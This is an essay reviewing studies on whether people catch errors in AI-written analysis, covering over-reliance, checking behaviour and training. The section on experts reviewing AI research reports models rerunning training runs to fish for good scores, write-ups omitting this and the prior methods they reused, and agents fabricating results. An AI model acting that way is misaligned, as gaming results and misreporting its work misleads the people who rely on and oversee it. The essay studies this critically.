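| | Groups right, unaided | Groups right, with AI candidates | Change |
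|---|---|---|---|
| **Sonnet right (653)** | 498 | 546 | +48 |
| **Sonnet wrong (347)** | 127 | 71 | −56 |
| **All (1,000)** | 625 | 617 | −8 |

With Sonnet's help, the groups gave 48 more correct answers where Sonnet was right and 56 fewer where it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. People moved towards Sonnet's answers in both cases. The 44% drop in correct answers where Sonnet was wrong matters most to anyone who employs people to catch the model's mistakes.

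The other form of help had much the same effect. Gemini 3 Flash split each question into parts, filled in the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the person. People's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions Gemini got wrong and rose by 11.5 points on the ones it got right. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, so a manager who tracked only that figure would have bought the tool without seeing that people corrected two fifths fewer of Gemini's errors.

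One result from the first form of help counts against premise 1 more than the averages do. Sometimes Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong but another candidate, shown on the screen with a rationale, was right. Among people who picked one of the candidates in these cases, only 11% picked the right one on the questions about deceptive messages, and 16% on questions about which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. They didn't know which candidate Sonnet preferred. There were at most three candidates, so picking one at random would have done better.

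In one of those preference questions, a user had asked about research into the bad effects of music on hormones. Both replies made the same four points, but one ended by asking whether they resembled what the user had seen in a film. The user preferred that reply, and so did all three unaided raters. The objection in Sonnet's rationale was that nothing had prompted the question about a film, and all three people who read the rationale chose the other reply. The objection was sensible given the text the raters saw, but they didn't see the earlier part of the conversation, in which the film had presumably come up.

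One reason not to rely too heavily on the exact figures is that Shi and colleagues counted the most common answer among three people, and a group of three usually does better than one person. On a set of factual search questions, for example, unaided groups scored 80.4% and unaided individuals 71.2%. An analyst alone with a memo is in the same position as the individuals.

The comparison is also observational, because the researchers collected the unaided and assisted answers in separate recruitment rounds and can't show that people were assigned to them at random. Some groups were tiny. On detailed unsafe plans for household robots, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the candidate answers, but all the unaided answers for the robot tasks came from only 11 people.

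Finally, "Sonnet wrong" means that Sonnet answered incorrectly when the researchers tested it separately, and people did not always see that same answer. On two of the eight sets of questions, Sonnet could search the web in the separate test but not while helping people. This difference probably explains much of the 26-point drop in accuracy on the factual search questions, but it is less likely to explain the losses on questions that Sonnet got wrong even with a search engine.

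### Saying "I don't know"

An analyst who is new to the tram line has no basis for accepting or rejecting a figure of 31,000 boardings a day. "I don't know" is the honest answer and the one most likely to send them to the operator's statistics. AI advice seems to make people much less likely to give that answer (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*).

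The researchers ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, who all got the same six questions about visual details in films and could decline to answer any of them. One question was about the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers picked details that hardly anyone writes about online, so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would get them wrong almost every time. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, and people who could consult the model declined 6%. In a replication that used recorded wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%.

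The other three experiments added a financial incentive for half of the participants, who earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In Study 2 they read this rule only at the start, while in Study 3 they saw a reminder with every question. Study 4 kept the reminders but showed the AI's answer automatically instead of on request.

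| | No AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, no money | AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Declined**, Study 2 | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Study 3 | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Study 4 | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| **Correct**, Study 2 | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Study 3 | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Study 4 | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

Without money at stake, people with AI answered more questions than people without it and got about a third as many right. Some of them must have given up an answer they knew or could have worked out. Only Study 2 measured confidence, which was 76 on a scale of 0 to 100 for people with AI and 30 for people without it.

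Putting money at stake helped a little. Participants in Study 3 asked for advice 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3, and in all three studies people with AI gave more correct answers when they could lose money. But they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI, and this cost them money. In Study 2, people with AI lost about 6 cents per question on average, compared with about 1 cent for people without it. Anyone who declined all six questions would have lost nothing.

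Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. That seems too strong, since participants presumably didn't know that the researchers had chosen questions to trip up the model, and most people find that chatbots answer factual questions fairly well. Newer models such as GPT-5.5 often got five of these six questions right. Declining less often when a chatbot offers an answer is a reasonable policy that happened to fail here. The jump in confidence is harder to defend, since participants didn't know which model they were consulting.

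The design also affects premise 1, because participants had almost no right advice to accept. Nobody can calculate a d′ from such data, and a participant who distrusted everything would have looked perfectly discerning. The improvement under the money condition could therefore be scepticism alone. The researchers say that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" disappears to the same extent when the AI is usually right, as it is in the tram memo.

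The experiments show how a checking routine could fail before it starts. An analyst has to rely on doubt to choose which figures to look up. If a fluent answer removes that doubt, the analyst won't look up the false boarding count.

### Subject knowledge, knowledge of AI and self-knowledge

Discernment might come from knowing the subject, from knowing how AI systems fail, or from knowing the limits of one's own knowledge, which is a separate skill. If subject knowledge matters most, employers could have their specialists check AI-written memos, but a general course might be enough for everyone if understanding AI failures matters more.

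Subject knowledge has the most support as an aid to discernment. In five of the datasets that Berger and colleagues used, the same people worked both with and without AI, and those who did well alone also did well with advice. This isn't quite evidence of discernment, because a good dermatologist who ignored the AI would also score well. Shi and colleagues offer closer evidence. On simple household tasks, unaided groups refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet would have accepted, and accepted only two that it would have refused. Most adults know what is dangerous in a kitchen, but the same groups also refused 15 safe instructions that Sonnet rightly accepted, so some of their advantage came from caution rather than knowledge.

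A professional background doesn't guarantee the relevant knowledge. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether tutors' remarks to students counted as effective praise. GPT-4 labelled each remark, and the researchers arranged for 16 of every 20 labels to be right. When people saw only the label, the results were:

| | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | d′ | c |
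|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tutors** | 79.4% | 66.0% | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| **Lay people** | 86.6% | 75.5% | 0.4 | −0.9 |

The tutors accepted fewer wrong labels than the lay people did, but also fewer right ones. Their d′ was the same, so they were more sceptical but no better at telling right labels from wrong. Because most of the labels were right, this scepticism didn't make them more accurate. Tutors judged 70.3% of the remarks correctly and lay people 74.2%, although a gap of that size could be chance.

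The tutors were apparently no more skilled at this task than the lay people, though they were more confident. Without any AI label, the tutors got 69.6% right and the lay people 71.4%, and everyone had just gone through the same short training on what effective praise is. The experiment therefore compares people by job title rather than by skill, so it doesn't show that expertise is useless.

Chen and colleagues' data also suggest that seeing a label can make people slightly less discerning. When the AI's label was hidden, tutors agreed with it on 75% of the remarks it got right and 52% of those it got wrong, which corresponds to a d′ of 0.6. For lay people, d′ was 0.7. Showing the label lowered both to 0.4. This may be noise, since each person saw only four wrong labels, but it fits the drop in useful corrections that Shi and colleagues found. Adding a written explanation made people accept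 more labels, both right and wrong.

There is surprisingly little evidence that knowing about AI helps people judge its analysis. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes two experiments in which about 500 people worked on logical reasoning tasks from the US law school admission test, half of them with ChatGPT. Participants then estimated how well they had done and earned extra pay for an accurate estimate. ChatGPT users did better than the others but overestimated their results across the board. Normally the weakest performers overestimate themselves the most, which is known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. That pattern disappeared among ChatGPT users, and those who considered themselves more AI-literate were more overconfident.

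Robin Welsch, a professor who worked on the study, suggests that AI literacy may be too technical to help people use AI well. A simpler explanation is that the participants rated their own literacy, and someone who overrates their knowledge of AI will probably overrate their test score as well. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that students' ratings of their own AI skills didn't predict how they managed their use of a language model or how well they did on a science task. The Aalto result is therefore evidence that people who think they understand AI overrate their performance, but it provides little evidence about people who really do understand it. Identifying those people would take a test of AI knowledge with right and wrong answers.

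Most participants rarely sent ChatGPT more than one prompt per question, and they often pasted in the question and took the answer. Someone who does that learns nothing about whether the task was hard or the reasoning weak, and so has little to base an estimate on. Researchers at Aalto University propose that AI systems ask users to explain their own reasoning, which would at least make users notice if they hadn't reasoned about the question themselves.

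People who misjudge their own knowledge can err in either direction. In the film experiments, people felt they knew things they didn't and accepted wrong answers. People who overrate their own ability may instead reject right ones. *Knowing About Knowing*, a 2023 experiment on logical reasoning, argued that an illusion of competence can hinder appropriate reliance on AI advice. The trained tutors seem to be an example, since they overrode a fifth of the correct labels on a task they were no better at than anyone else.

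Self-knowledge can't replace knowledge of trams, but it can help an analyst see which figures to look up, such as how many people board. Knowledge of AI might help in a similar way, for instance by reminding them to open the citations, though none of these studies tested that directly.

### Experts who saw through AI-written research

Subject experts have recently found AI systems failing at work much harder than film trivia. Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of computing time each on specialised chips and told them to invent a new way of training language models. The researchers compared the results with those of a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Fable 5's method made no improvement (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

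The models' own write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a good score for a method that did little. In working notes that the researchers read afterwards, Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention its reruns. Both write-ups also described their methods at length but barely acknowledged the earlier work they built on.

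Epoch's researchers saw through this, but they had much more than the write-ups to work from. They knew the field, and they had time, transcripts of the models' work, and a human result on the same problem for comparison. They concluded that they needed to check each result. Without the transcripts and the comparison, they might not have noticed the reruns.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used even better-informed judges. The team gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading AI conference. They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, and rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out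 of 5.

One of the agents tried a handful of signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". The tram memo's claim about ridership in the other city has the same sort of fault. Even if each experimental result was accurate, the conclusion didn't follow, and pointing this out took someone who knew what else the agent could have tried.

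These reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in their own way, so they may have been harsher than usual. Another problem is that both papers were bad. Kirgis and colleagues also had AI reviewers assess the drafts, and point out that the consistent rejections from the agents' own reviewer might reflect good judgement or just a habit of rejecting everything. The same applies to the human reviewers' scores. Their written comments are better evidence because they identify specific faults that other people can confirm.

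The AI reviews listed many of the same faults, including that six hand-picked statistics couldn't establish a general negative. But they mixed the fatal objections with many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally serious, usually by adding a caveat. The human reviewers could tell which objections were fatal, and someone checking a memo needs to be able to do the same.

Premise 1 therefore holds for some people in some conditions. Specialists who know the exact question and can examine the work behind the finished text recognise unsound AI analysis. The people in the larger experiments had neither advantage, and they told right advice from wrong only slightly better than chance. Most analysts who receive an AI-written memo fall somewhere in between. They know the city and perhaps the tram line, but they haven't spent months on the question.

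### Errors that leave nothing to doubt

Discernment depends on a reader noticing that something seems wrong, and some errors give no such sign. The false boarding count is one example, and an entire study can be another. *Into the Unknown* (2026) notes that an AI-written paper can read as sound even if nobody ran the experiments as described, and cites an earlier benchmark in which coding agents fabricated or invalidated results in roughly 80% of tasks. A plausible invented result will look sound even to a reader who knows the subject well. But the claim is at least stated on the page, so a reader who decides to check it can find out that it's false.

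An omission, such as the full depot, gives the analyst nothing to accept or reject, so it doesn't enter the calculation of d′. Even perfect sensitivity wouldn't help. At most, the memo implies that it covers everything important, and a reader has little besides its length and polish to judge that by.

The write-ups in Epoch's test had this problem throughout. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue, but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already existed, or both. In a later run, a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got the best score by partly rebuilding the human-written method, which it had probably come across in training, but it never mentioned that method. The researchers could tell because they knew the method well and could see that Astra had searched the code for the method's name. The idea would have seemed original to a reader who had never heard of the method.

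In the other test, the agents' papers cited far fewer references than the original papers. One cited 36 where the original had 69, and the other cited 16 where the original had 52. Yet both reviewers said the agents' literature reviews had impressed them. Thirty-six references look like plenty to a reader who hasn't seen the longer list, and very few readers of an AI-written report have a longer list to compare.

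To notice an omission, a reader needs something to compare the text with. The reviewers had their own paper, and Epoch had the human result. Before opening the memo, the analyst could list what a tram extension needs: track, power, drivers, more trams and a depot to park them in at night. A retired depot manager could notice the omission without a list. Someone who reads the memo first will probably think about the topics it covers, which don't include the depot.

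## Diligence, or checking in a way that can find the error

Once someone notices that the memo never mentions the depot, somebody still has to ring the depot and ask whether it has room. The second premise of the argument for relying on people is that they will make checks like this when it matters.

The analyst might doubt the figure of 31,000 boardings a day but do nothing about it. They might confirm only that the same figure appears in the memo's table, which couldn't expose the error. Or they might open the operator's statistics, see 23,000, and either correct the memo or leave it alone because they assume the operator counts differently. In every case but the first, the analyst could honestly tell a manager that they had checked the figure, but only correcting the memo keeps the error out.

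### Programmers and silent defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) followed this whole sequence in 36 people programming with an AI agent. Code differs from a policy memo, but it suits this kind of study because researchers can check whether it works.

Each participant did six short Python tasks, such as adding up members' charges and refunds. The agent wrote the code, and participants had to get it past a set of automatic checks before handing it in. The instructions explained that these checks covered only basic functionality. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the checks fail, and in the other two it had a silent defect that the checks didn't pick up. In the billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

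The researchers measured oversight in three ways. Perceived oversight is how confident participants were in the result and how thoroughly they thought they had checked it, each rated from 1 to 5. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did, such as reading the code, running it on their own examples or questioning the agent. Effective oversight is whether they fixed the silent defect. Someone who distrusted everything the agent wrote would get no credit on this last measure without also finding the defect.

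Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Here is how far they got:

| | Round 1 (36 defects) | Round 2 (35 defects) | Both (71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the automatic ones | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Fixed it by this route | 9 | 17 | 26 |
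| Fixed it by any route | 10 | 18 | 28 |

An employer who recorded only whether people made an extra check would have seen a rate of 92%. Of the 43 defects that participants didn't fix, they had skipped all extra checks in only six cases. In another 23, they had made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example that came with the task or asking the agent to "check" its work.

The billing task shows why generic checks fail. A charge and an equal refund should total zero, but the agent's code got this wrong. The supplied example wouldn't necessarily expose the error, and neither would a sensible test of a cancelled charge. To think of testing an equal refund, a person has to consider what the code is for and how it might go wrong. Likewise, the tram analyst would learn more about the other city by asking about fares than by confirming the ridership figure.

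Some participants had the agent do the checking too. One asked it to write tests and then ran them, which helps only if the person knows what the tests cover. Another participant noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the code ignored capital letters, tested that separately, and found that the code failed.

In five cases participants ran a test that exposed the defect but didn't realise what the result meant. In the tram example, this would be like opening the operator's statistics, seeing 23,000, and mistaking it for the weekend figure.

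Participants' confidence was almost no help in telling good results from bad. They rated it 4 or 5 in 79% of the cases where they had missed the defect. In the hardest task, the agent's code merged back-to-back classes into one booking. Only one of 12 participants fixed this, yet the group's average confidence was 4.1. In the billing task, nine of 12 succeeded, and average confidence was 4.5.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only when the researchers compared ratings from the same person. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. People who generally rated themselves high were not reliably more thorough than people who rated themselves low. A manager could therefore learn something from an analyst who admits to checking a memo less carefully than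 usual, but would learn little from comparing two analysts' self-ratings.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone on repairing the code after finding the fault, so the gap doesn't by itself show that people should take longer. The billing task also had the highest success rate and the shortest average time of the six, while participants spent 8.7 minutes on the bookings task and nearly all failed. Time seems to help only if the person has some idea of what to look for.

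Participants resolved 27.8% of silent defects in round one and 51.4% in round two, after seeing how their first three solutions had turned out. They made extra checks just as often as before, but more of those checks led them to the defect. This suggests that people can get better at checking without doing more of it. But every participant saw the results, so the study can't separate the effect of feedback from that of practice. One participant also said that failing a task had made them suspect "a trap in the questions", a suspicion that is reasonable in an experiment but less likely at work. Average confidence hardly changed, going from 4.17 to 4.09.

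Participants with more Python skill resolved more of the silent defects (16.7% for beginners, 39.1% for intermediate programmers and 57.1% for advanced ones). Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This fits the evidence on discernment, where subject knowledge was also the best-supported factor. However, there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and participants rated their own skill.

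A visible failure may make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, finding one error in a memo where nine claims out of ten are right may do little to help an analyst catch the next, because several correct claims will usually come in between.

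The sample was small, the tasks were short, and the researchers had planted the defects themselves. The success rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so another six tasks could easily have given an average well above or below 39%. I'd put more weight on where the checks failed than on the exact rate.

The experiment also did not fairly test the "when it matters" part of the premise, because little was at stake. One participant said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would check more if the stakes were high.

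The researchers heard similar things in earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI. People said they looked harder at important work and let unimportant work through, which is roughly what premise 2 predicts. They also said they checked less when they were in a hurry, and one called skipping checks "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. But important work is often urgent. The tram memo matters most on the morning of the council meeting, when the analyst has the least time to look anything up.

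### Doubting without checking

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to chatbots that companies, hospitals and employers offer under their own names. People usually use these chatbots to get something done, such as changing a booking, not to judge whether the answers are true. The review distinguishes between doubting an answer, verifying it and relying on it, and between attempted and successful verification.

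All 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues classify examined reliance. Six examined verification and two examined doubt, but none examined both, so it is hard to say how often people doubt an answer and then fail to check it. A few of the studies do offer clues.

Spearing and colleagues tried to discredit AI as a source before people read misinformation that an AI had written. Participants came to trust AI less in general, but the misinformation influenced their reasoning as much as before. Kıyak and colleagues showed medical students the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but the warning didn't change how the students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice.

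This needn't mean that people are lazy, because a general warning gives them no reason to suspect any particular claim. The tram analyst may believe that one claim in ten is wrong and still see nothing odd about the boarding count.

An experiment by Liu and colleagues is a closer example of people doubting an answer without checking it. The researchers inserted plausible misinformation into a language model's answers while 77 people used it to solve quizzes, summarise articles and plan trips. The people who over-relied most tended to copy whole paragraphs and return to the model repeatedly, and they accepted misinformation despite hesitating over it. They apparently had some doubt about a specific passage but did not pursue it.

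### Finding an error without acting on it

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) studied what people do once they disagree with an AI. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 educational videos on ten qualities, including factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with false ones at least two points off on a five-point scale, which left 26 usable planted errors. They told the raters that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had planted errors.

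The raters disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct scores. That corresponds to a d′ of about 1.1, much better than the 0.4 in the large collection of advice studies. The raters had some advantages, though, because they had already scored each video themselves and the researchers had removed planted errors that took outside knowledge to spot. They caught bigger errors more often, from 29% for a gap of two points to 55% for a gap of four.

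The raters seldom changed their own scores, revising 21% when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their scores.

In the experiment, the raters' own scores were already on the page, so a rater who spotted a false AI score could respond correctly by doing nothing. In the tram memo, the AI's text stays in unless the analyst takes it out. The experiment therefore shows that people can disagree with an AI and leave their own scores unchanged, but it can't show how often they would leave an error in an AI's draft.

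The programming study is better evidence on that point, because the agent's code stayed in place until someone changed it. Participants who recognised a defect by testing fixed it in 26 of 30 cases. Failing to act was a fairly small problem in that study compared with generic checking, which occurred in 23 cases.

### When a check is worth its cost

Checking takes time, so even a very diligent analyst shouldn't check everything. A check is worth making if

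p × q × L > k

where p is the chance that the claim is wrong, q is the chance that the check finds the error if there is one, L is the loss if the error gets through, and k is the cost of the check. (This assumes that the analyst fixes any error they find.)

Suppose a claim in the memo has a 10% chance of being wrong, an error in it would cost the city £2,000, and looking it up takes £20 of the analyst's time. If the check would find an error half the time, it is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × £2,000 = £100, five times what it costs. If the analyst spends the same £20 on a generic check with a 5% chance of finding an error, such as rereading the paragraph for coherence, the check is worth only £10, less than it costs.

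These values of q are close to the results of the programming study. Participants who checked something relevant to the task then fixed the defect in 65% of cases, while generic checks hardly ever led to a fix. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of relevant checks, because people who understood the task better probably chose better checks and interpreted the results better.

Many generic checks cost far less than £20. Typing "are you sure?" takes a few seconds, and at a cost of 10p it would easily pass the test. But it may reassure the analyst, who then doesn't open the operator's statistics. It shouldn't reassure them much, because if a claim has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance is still about 9.5% after a generic check finds nothing, compared with about 5.3% after the better check finds nothing. The programmers who gave themselves a 4 or 5 after missing a defect seem to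 have treated weak evidence as strong.

The formula also shows that discernment makes diligence more valuable, partly by raising q. A knowledgeable person knows which source or test would expose an error and can recognise the error when it appears. In one video from the EduPanel study, the narrator placed DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI system detected the mistake, but all 12 raters had accepted the explanation, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge. Even if the raters had diligently watched the video again, they probably would still have missed the mistake.

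The other reason is that discernment helps people choose what to check. Analyst C, the most discerning of the three in the earlier example, suspected 17 claims, eight of which were wrong. If C looks up only those 17, p is 47% instead of 10%, and each check is worth about £470. The 17 checks would cost £340 in total and find four errors on average. An analyst with no discernment who looked up 17 claims at random would spend the same and find fewer than one error on average.

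Checking also makes discernment more valuable. Nine of the 17 claims C finds suspicious are right, and C would have struck them out on instinct. Looking them up gives C a chance to keep them. The formula leaves out this benefit, so it understates the value of checking claims the analyst would otherwise reject.

The loss an error would cause varies between claims even more than the analyst's suspicion does. With the same p, q and k as before, a check is worth making only if the error would cost more than £400. That rules out most footnotes and makes the boarding count one of the first things to check, since other figures depend on it. The 4D framework lacks a rule for choosing what to check, but this gives the analyst a rough one, which is to look up the claims that would change the recommendation if they were wrong, beginning with those that seem odd.

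The analyst doesn't know p or q. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, reports an argument by Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech, that this uncertainty makes checking such a burden. A checker doesn't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like, so it is much less obvious when to stop than it generally is for someone writing a draft. In principle, the analyst should stop when the next check is worth less than the effort it takes. To judge that, they need a rough idea of the error rate, for instance from a trial on old tram projects. They will also need to update this estimate, since each check is worth less as AI makes fewer mistakes.

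The analyst can add "is anything important missing?" to the list of things to check. An hour with someone who has run a tram depot might cost £50 and have a good chance of revealing a multimillion-pound problem, which makes it a better use of time than confirming another dozen figures.

The analyst also spends the afternoon checking, while the city loses the £2,000 if an error gets through. A check may therefore be worthwhile for the city but not for the analyst, unless the analyst has to answer for the memo.

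### How often workers say they check

Surveys cover far more people than experiments do, and they cover ordinary work rather than planted errors. But they rely on people's accounts of their own checking, and the programmers' accounts were often wrong.

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed knowledge workers in 2025 about critical thinking and generative AI. According to Welzel and Vincent, people who used the tools often reported less mental effort. *Why it is worth making an effort with GenAI* (2025) describes what seems to be the same survey, in which workers put less effort into finding and organising information and more into checking the AI's output at the end. Both findings can be true if workers spend less effort overall but more of it on checking.

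Lee and colleagues also found that workers with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability at the task reported more. Trust in AI may make people careless, or people may trust AI more on easy tasks, where there is less to check. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations. It also measures how much thinking people believe they did, which is closer to perceived oversight than to effective oversight.

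Other surveys cover checking more directly, and their results differ widely. Cawley (2026), in *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'*, reported in October that barely any workers verify the information AI gives them. According to Onrec, a recruitment news site, UK employees say they spend almost as long checking AI as using it, and 51% find the checking frustrating. These findings can hardly both describe the typical worker unless people mean very different things by checking.

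An April survey by Resume Now, which sells an AI résumé builder, falls in between. Trade and Industry Development's *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output* (2026) reports that 35% of over 1,000 employed US adults said they rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it. The 35% could be a share of AI users or of all workers. If it is a share of all workers, about two thirds of those who use AI rarely or only occasionally review its output, since Resume Now reports on its own site that AI plays some role in the working week for 52% of workers.

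The wording of the question also matters. In August, *Workplace Trust in AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported that 97% of workers put human judgement first, a finding that *No AI takeover* (Human Resources Director, 2026) also links to Resume Now. A worker could truthfully be in both the 97% and the 35% by thinking about a problem before turning to AI and then using its answer without reading it.

Doubt about workplace AI is common, but it doesn't reliably lead to checking. In a 2026 survey by the outsourcing company Connext Global, summarised by HR Dive, only 17% of US adults called workplace AI reliable without human oversight. *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job don't trust it* (Desmarais, 2025) describes a survey in which most employees admitted that they don't fact-check AI's results before using them.

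A survey of US engineers is more useful than most because it covers the kinds of checks they make. Allwork.Space (2026) reports that 52% do quick manual calculations and 29% consult textbooks or industry manuals. A quick calculation is a good way to catch an arithmetic mistake, but it can't catch a wrong input. If the tram analyst recalculates the revenue forecast from 31,000 boardings, the answer will match the memo's because both use the same input.

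People probably overstate their checking in surveys, since few want to admit to passing on work they haven't read. Anthropic's AI Fluency Index understates it, because it can only detect checks that people make inside the chat. The true rate is likely between the two, which is a very wide range.

Even an accurate rate wouldn't settle premise 2. The programmers made extra checks in 92% of cases and still missed most of the silent defects, so a workforce that always checked could still catch few errors. The premise is believable if it means only that people usually do something to check work they consider important. But the argument for relying on people depends on their making checks that could find the error, and the evidence for that is much weaker, especially when they don't know the subject well.

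The people who receive the analysis may not catch errors the analyst misses. In *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, Peck (2026) reports on a survey in which the research company Charter questioned 5,002 US office workers who use AI. The survey found that 32.8% of executives and 34.8% of managers trust AI more than their own judgement, compared with 16.3% of staff who manage nobody. Peck points out that the survey measured trust, not whether executives follow AI's advice on important decisions. Executives may also ask about subjects they know less well, where trusting AI more could be sensible. But if the head of the transport department trusts AI more than their own judgement, the analyst's check of the boarding count may well be the last one before the council votes.

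## Whether training reduces over-reliance

The third premise of the argument for relying on people is that training reduces over-reliance. The transport department could, for example, send the analyst on a course before the next memo arrives. If the course worked, the analyst would accept fewer of the ten wrong claims without rejecting many more of the 90 right ones.

Few studies of training have counted both. The studies also differ in whether participants only hear that AI makes mistakes or have to deal with actual mistakes.

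### Warnings and short lessons

The simplest training is a short text to read. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested this with 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school. All of them read a short introduction to ChatGPT. The 19 students in the training group also read about how it predicts text, its limitations and risks, and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of hallucinations. They spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading, compared with 0.9 minutes for the 17 students in the control group.

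The students then worked on eight maths puzzles meant for children four or five years younger. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, which was right for four and wrong for four. Students could either use that solution or pick from the remaining answers.

| | Wrong solutions accepted | Right solutions rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Control group** | 55.9% | 19.1% | 0.73 | −0.5 |
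| **Trained group** | 48.7% | 36.8% | 0.37 | −0.2 |

(The last two columns come from applying the formulas for sensitivity and scepticism to the group averages.)

The trained students accepted slightly fewer wrong solutions, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They also rejected nearly twice as many right ones, and chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in 40. Their d′ was half the control group's, and they were more sceptical. If the text did anything, it seems to have made students warier of all solutions, whether right or wrong.

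If the same rates applied to the tram memo, the text would help the analyst catch 0.7 more of the ten errors, but the analyst would also reject 16 more correct claims, or 22 for each extra error caught. In the earlier example, being as strict as analyst B instead of analyst A meant rejecting only about six correct claims per extra error caught.

The sample is tiny, though. The results are compatible with the text cutting acceptance of wrong solutions by 27 percentage points or raising it by 13. The fall in d′ could be due to chance, since each student saw only four wrong solutions. Puppart and Aru also excluded five students who had read the longer text in under 30 seconds. This removed some of the least careful people from the trained group only, which should have made the training look better than it was.

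Students also needed to be able to solve the puzzles, which they couldn't learn from the text. They rejected 69 wrong solutions but found the right answer after only 22 of those rejections (32%), when guessing among four options would give 25%. Most of them apparently couldn't solve the puzzle, so they had little basis for judging ChatGPT's reasoning. This fits the earlier finding that subject knowledge is the best-supported aid to discernment.

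Some other texts have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin, in which a short warning that an AI system performs worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. They also cite a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel, in which a five-minute text on AI literacy reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust the simulated AI systems used in earlier experiments differently from a chatbot they know.

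The content of the warning could also matter. Chiang and Yin's text described a situation in which the AI was likely to fail, so people had some idea which answers to doubt. A general warning like "ChatGPT can make mistakes" applies equally to all 100 claims in the tram memo. If the warning instead said that ChatGPT often takes ridership figures from old consultants' reports, the analyst would know to check the boarding count first.

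### When a lesson teaches people to use the tool

*How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2023 experiment at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in which a short lesson may have made things worse. BCG gave some of its junior consultants a business case about a fictional clothing company and asked them which of its three brands it should invest in to increase revenue. The case included a spreadsheet that looked complete, but interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. The researchers had designed the case so that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would get it wrong on a first attempt.

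One group of consultants worked without AI, another used GPT-4, and a third used GPT-4 after a 30-minute lesson. In the lesson, the third group learned good practice for using the model, saw it applied to a sample task, and tried it on a task they had just completed without AI. They also saw an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning and a warning against relying on it heavily for such problems.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and the lesson |
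|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time on the task | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the recommendation (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

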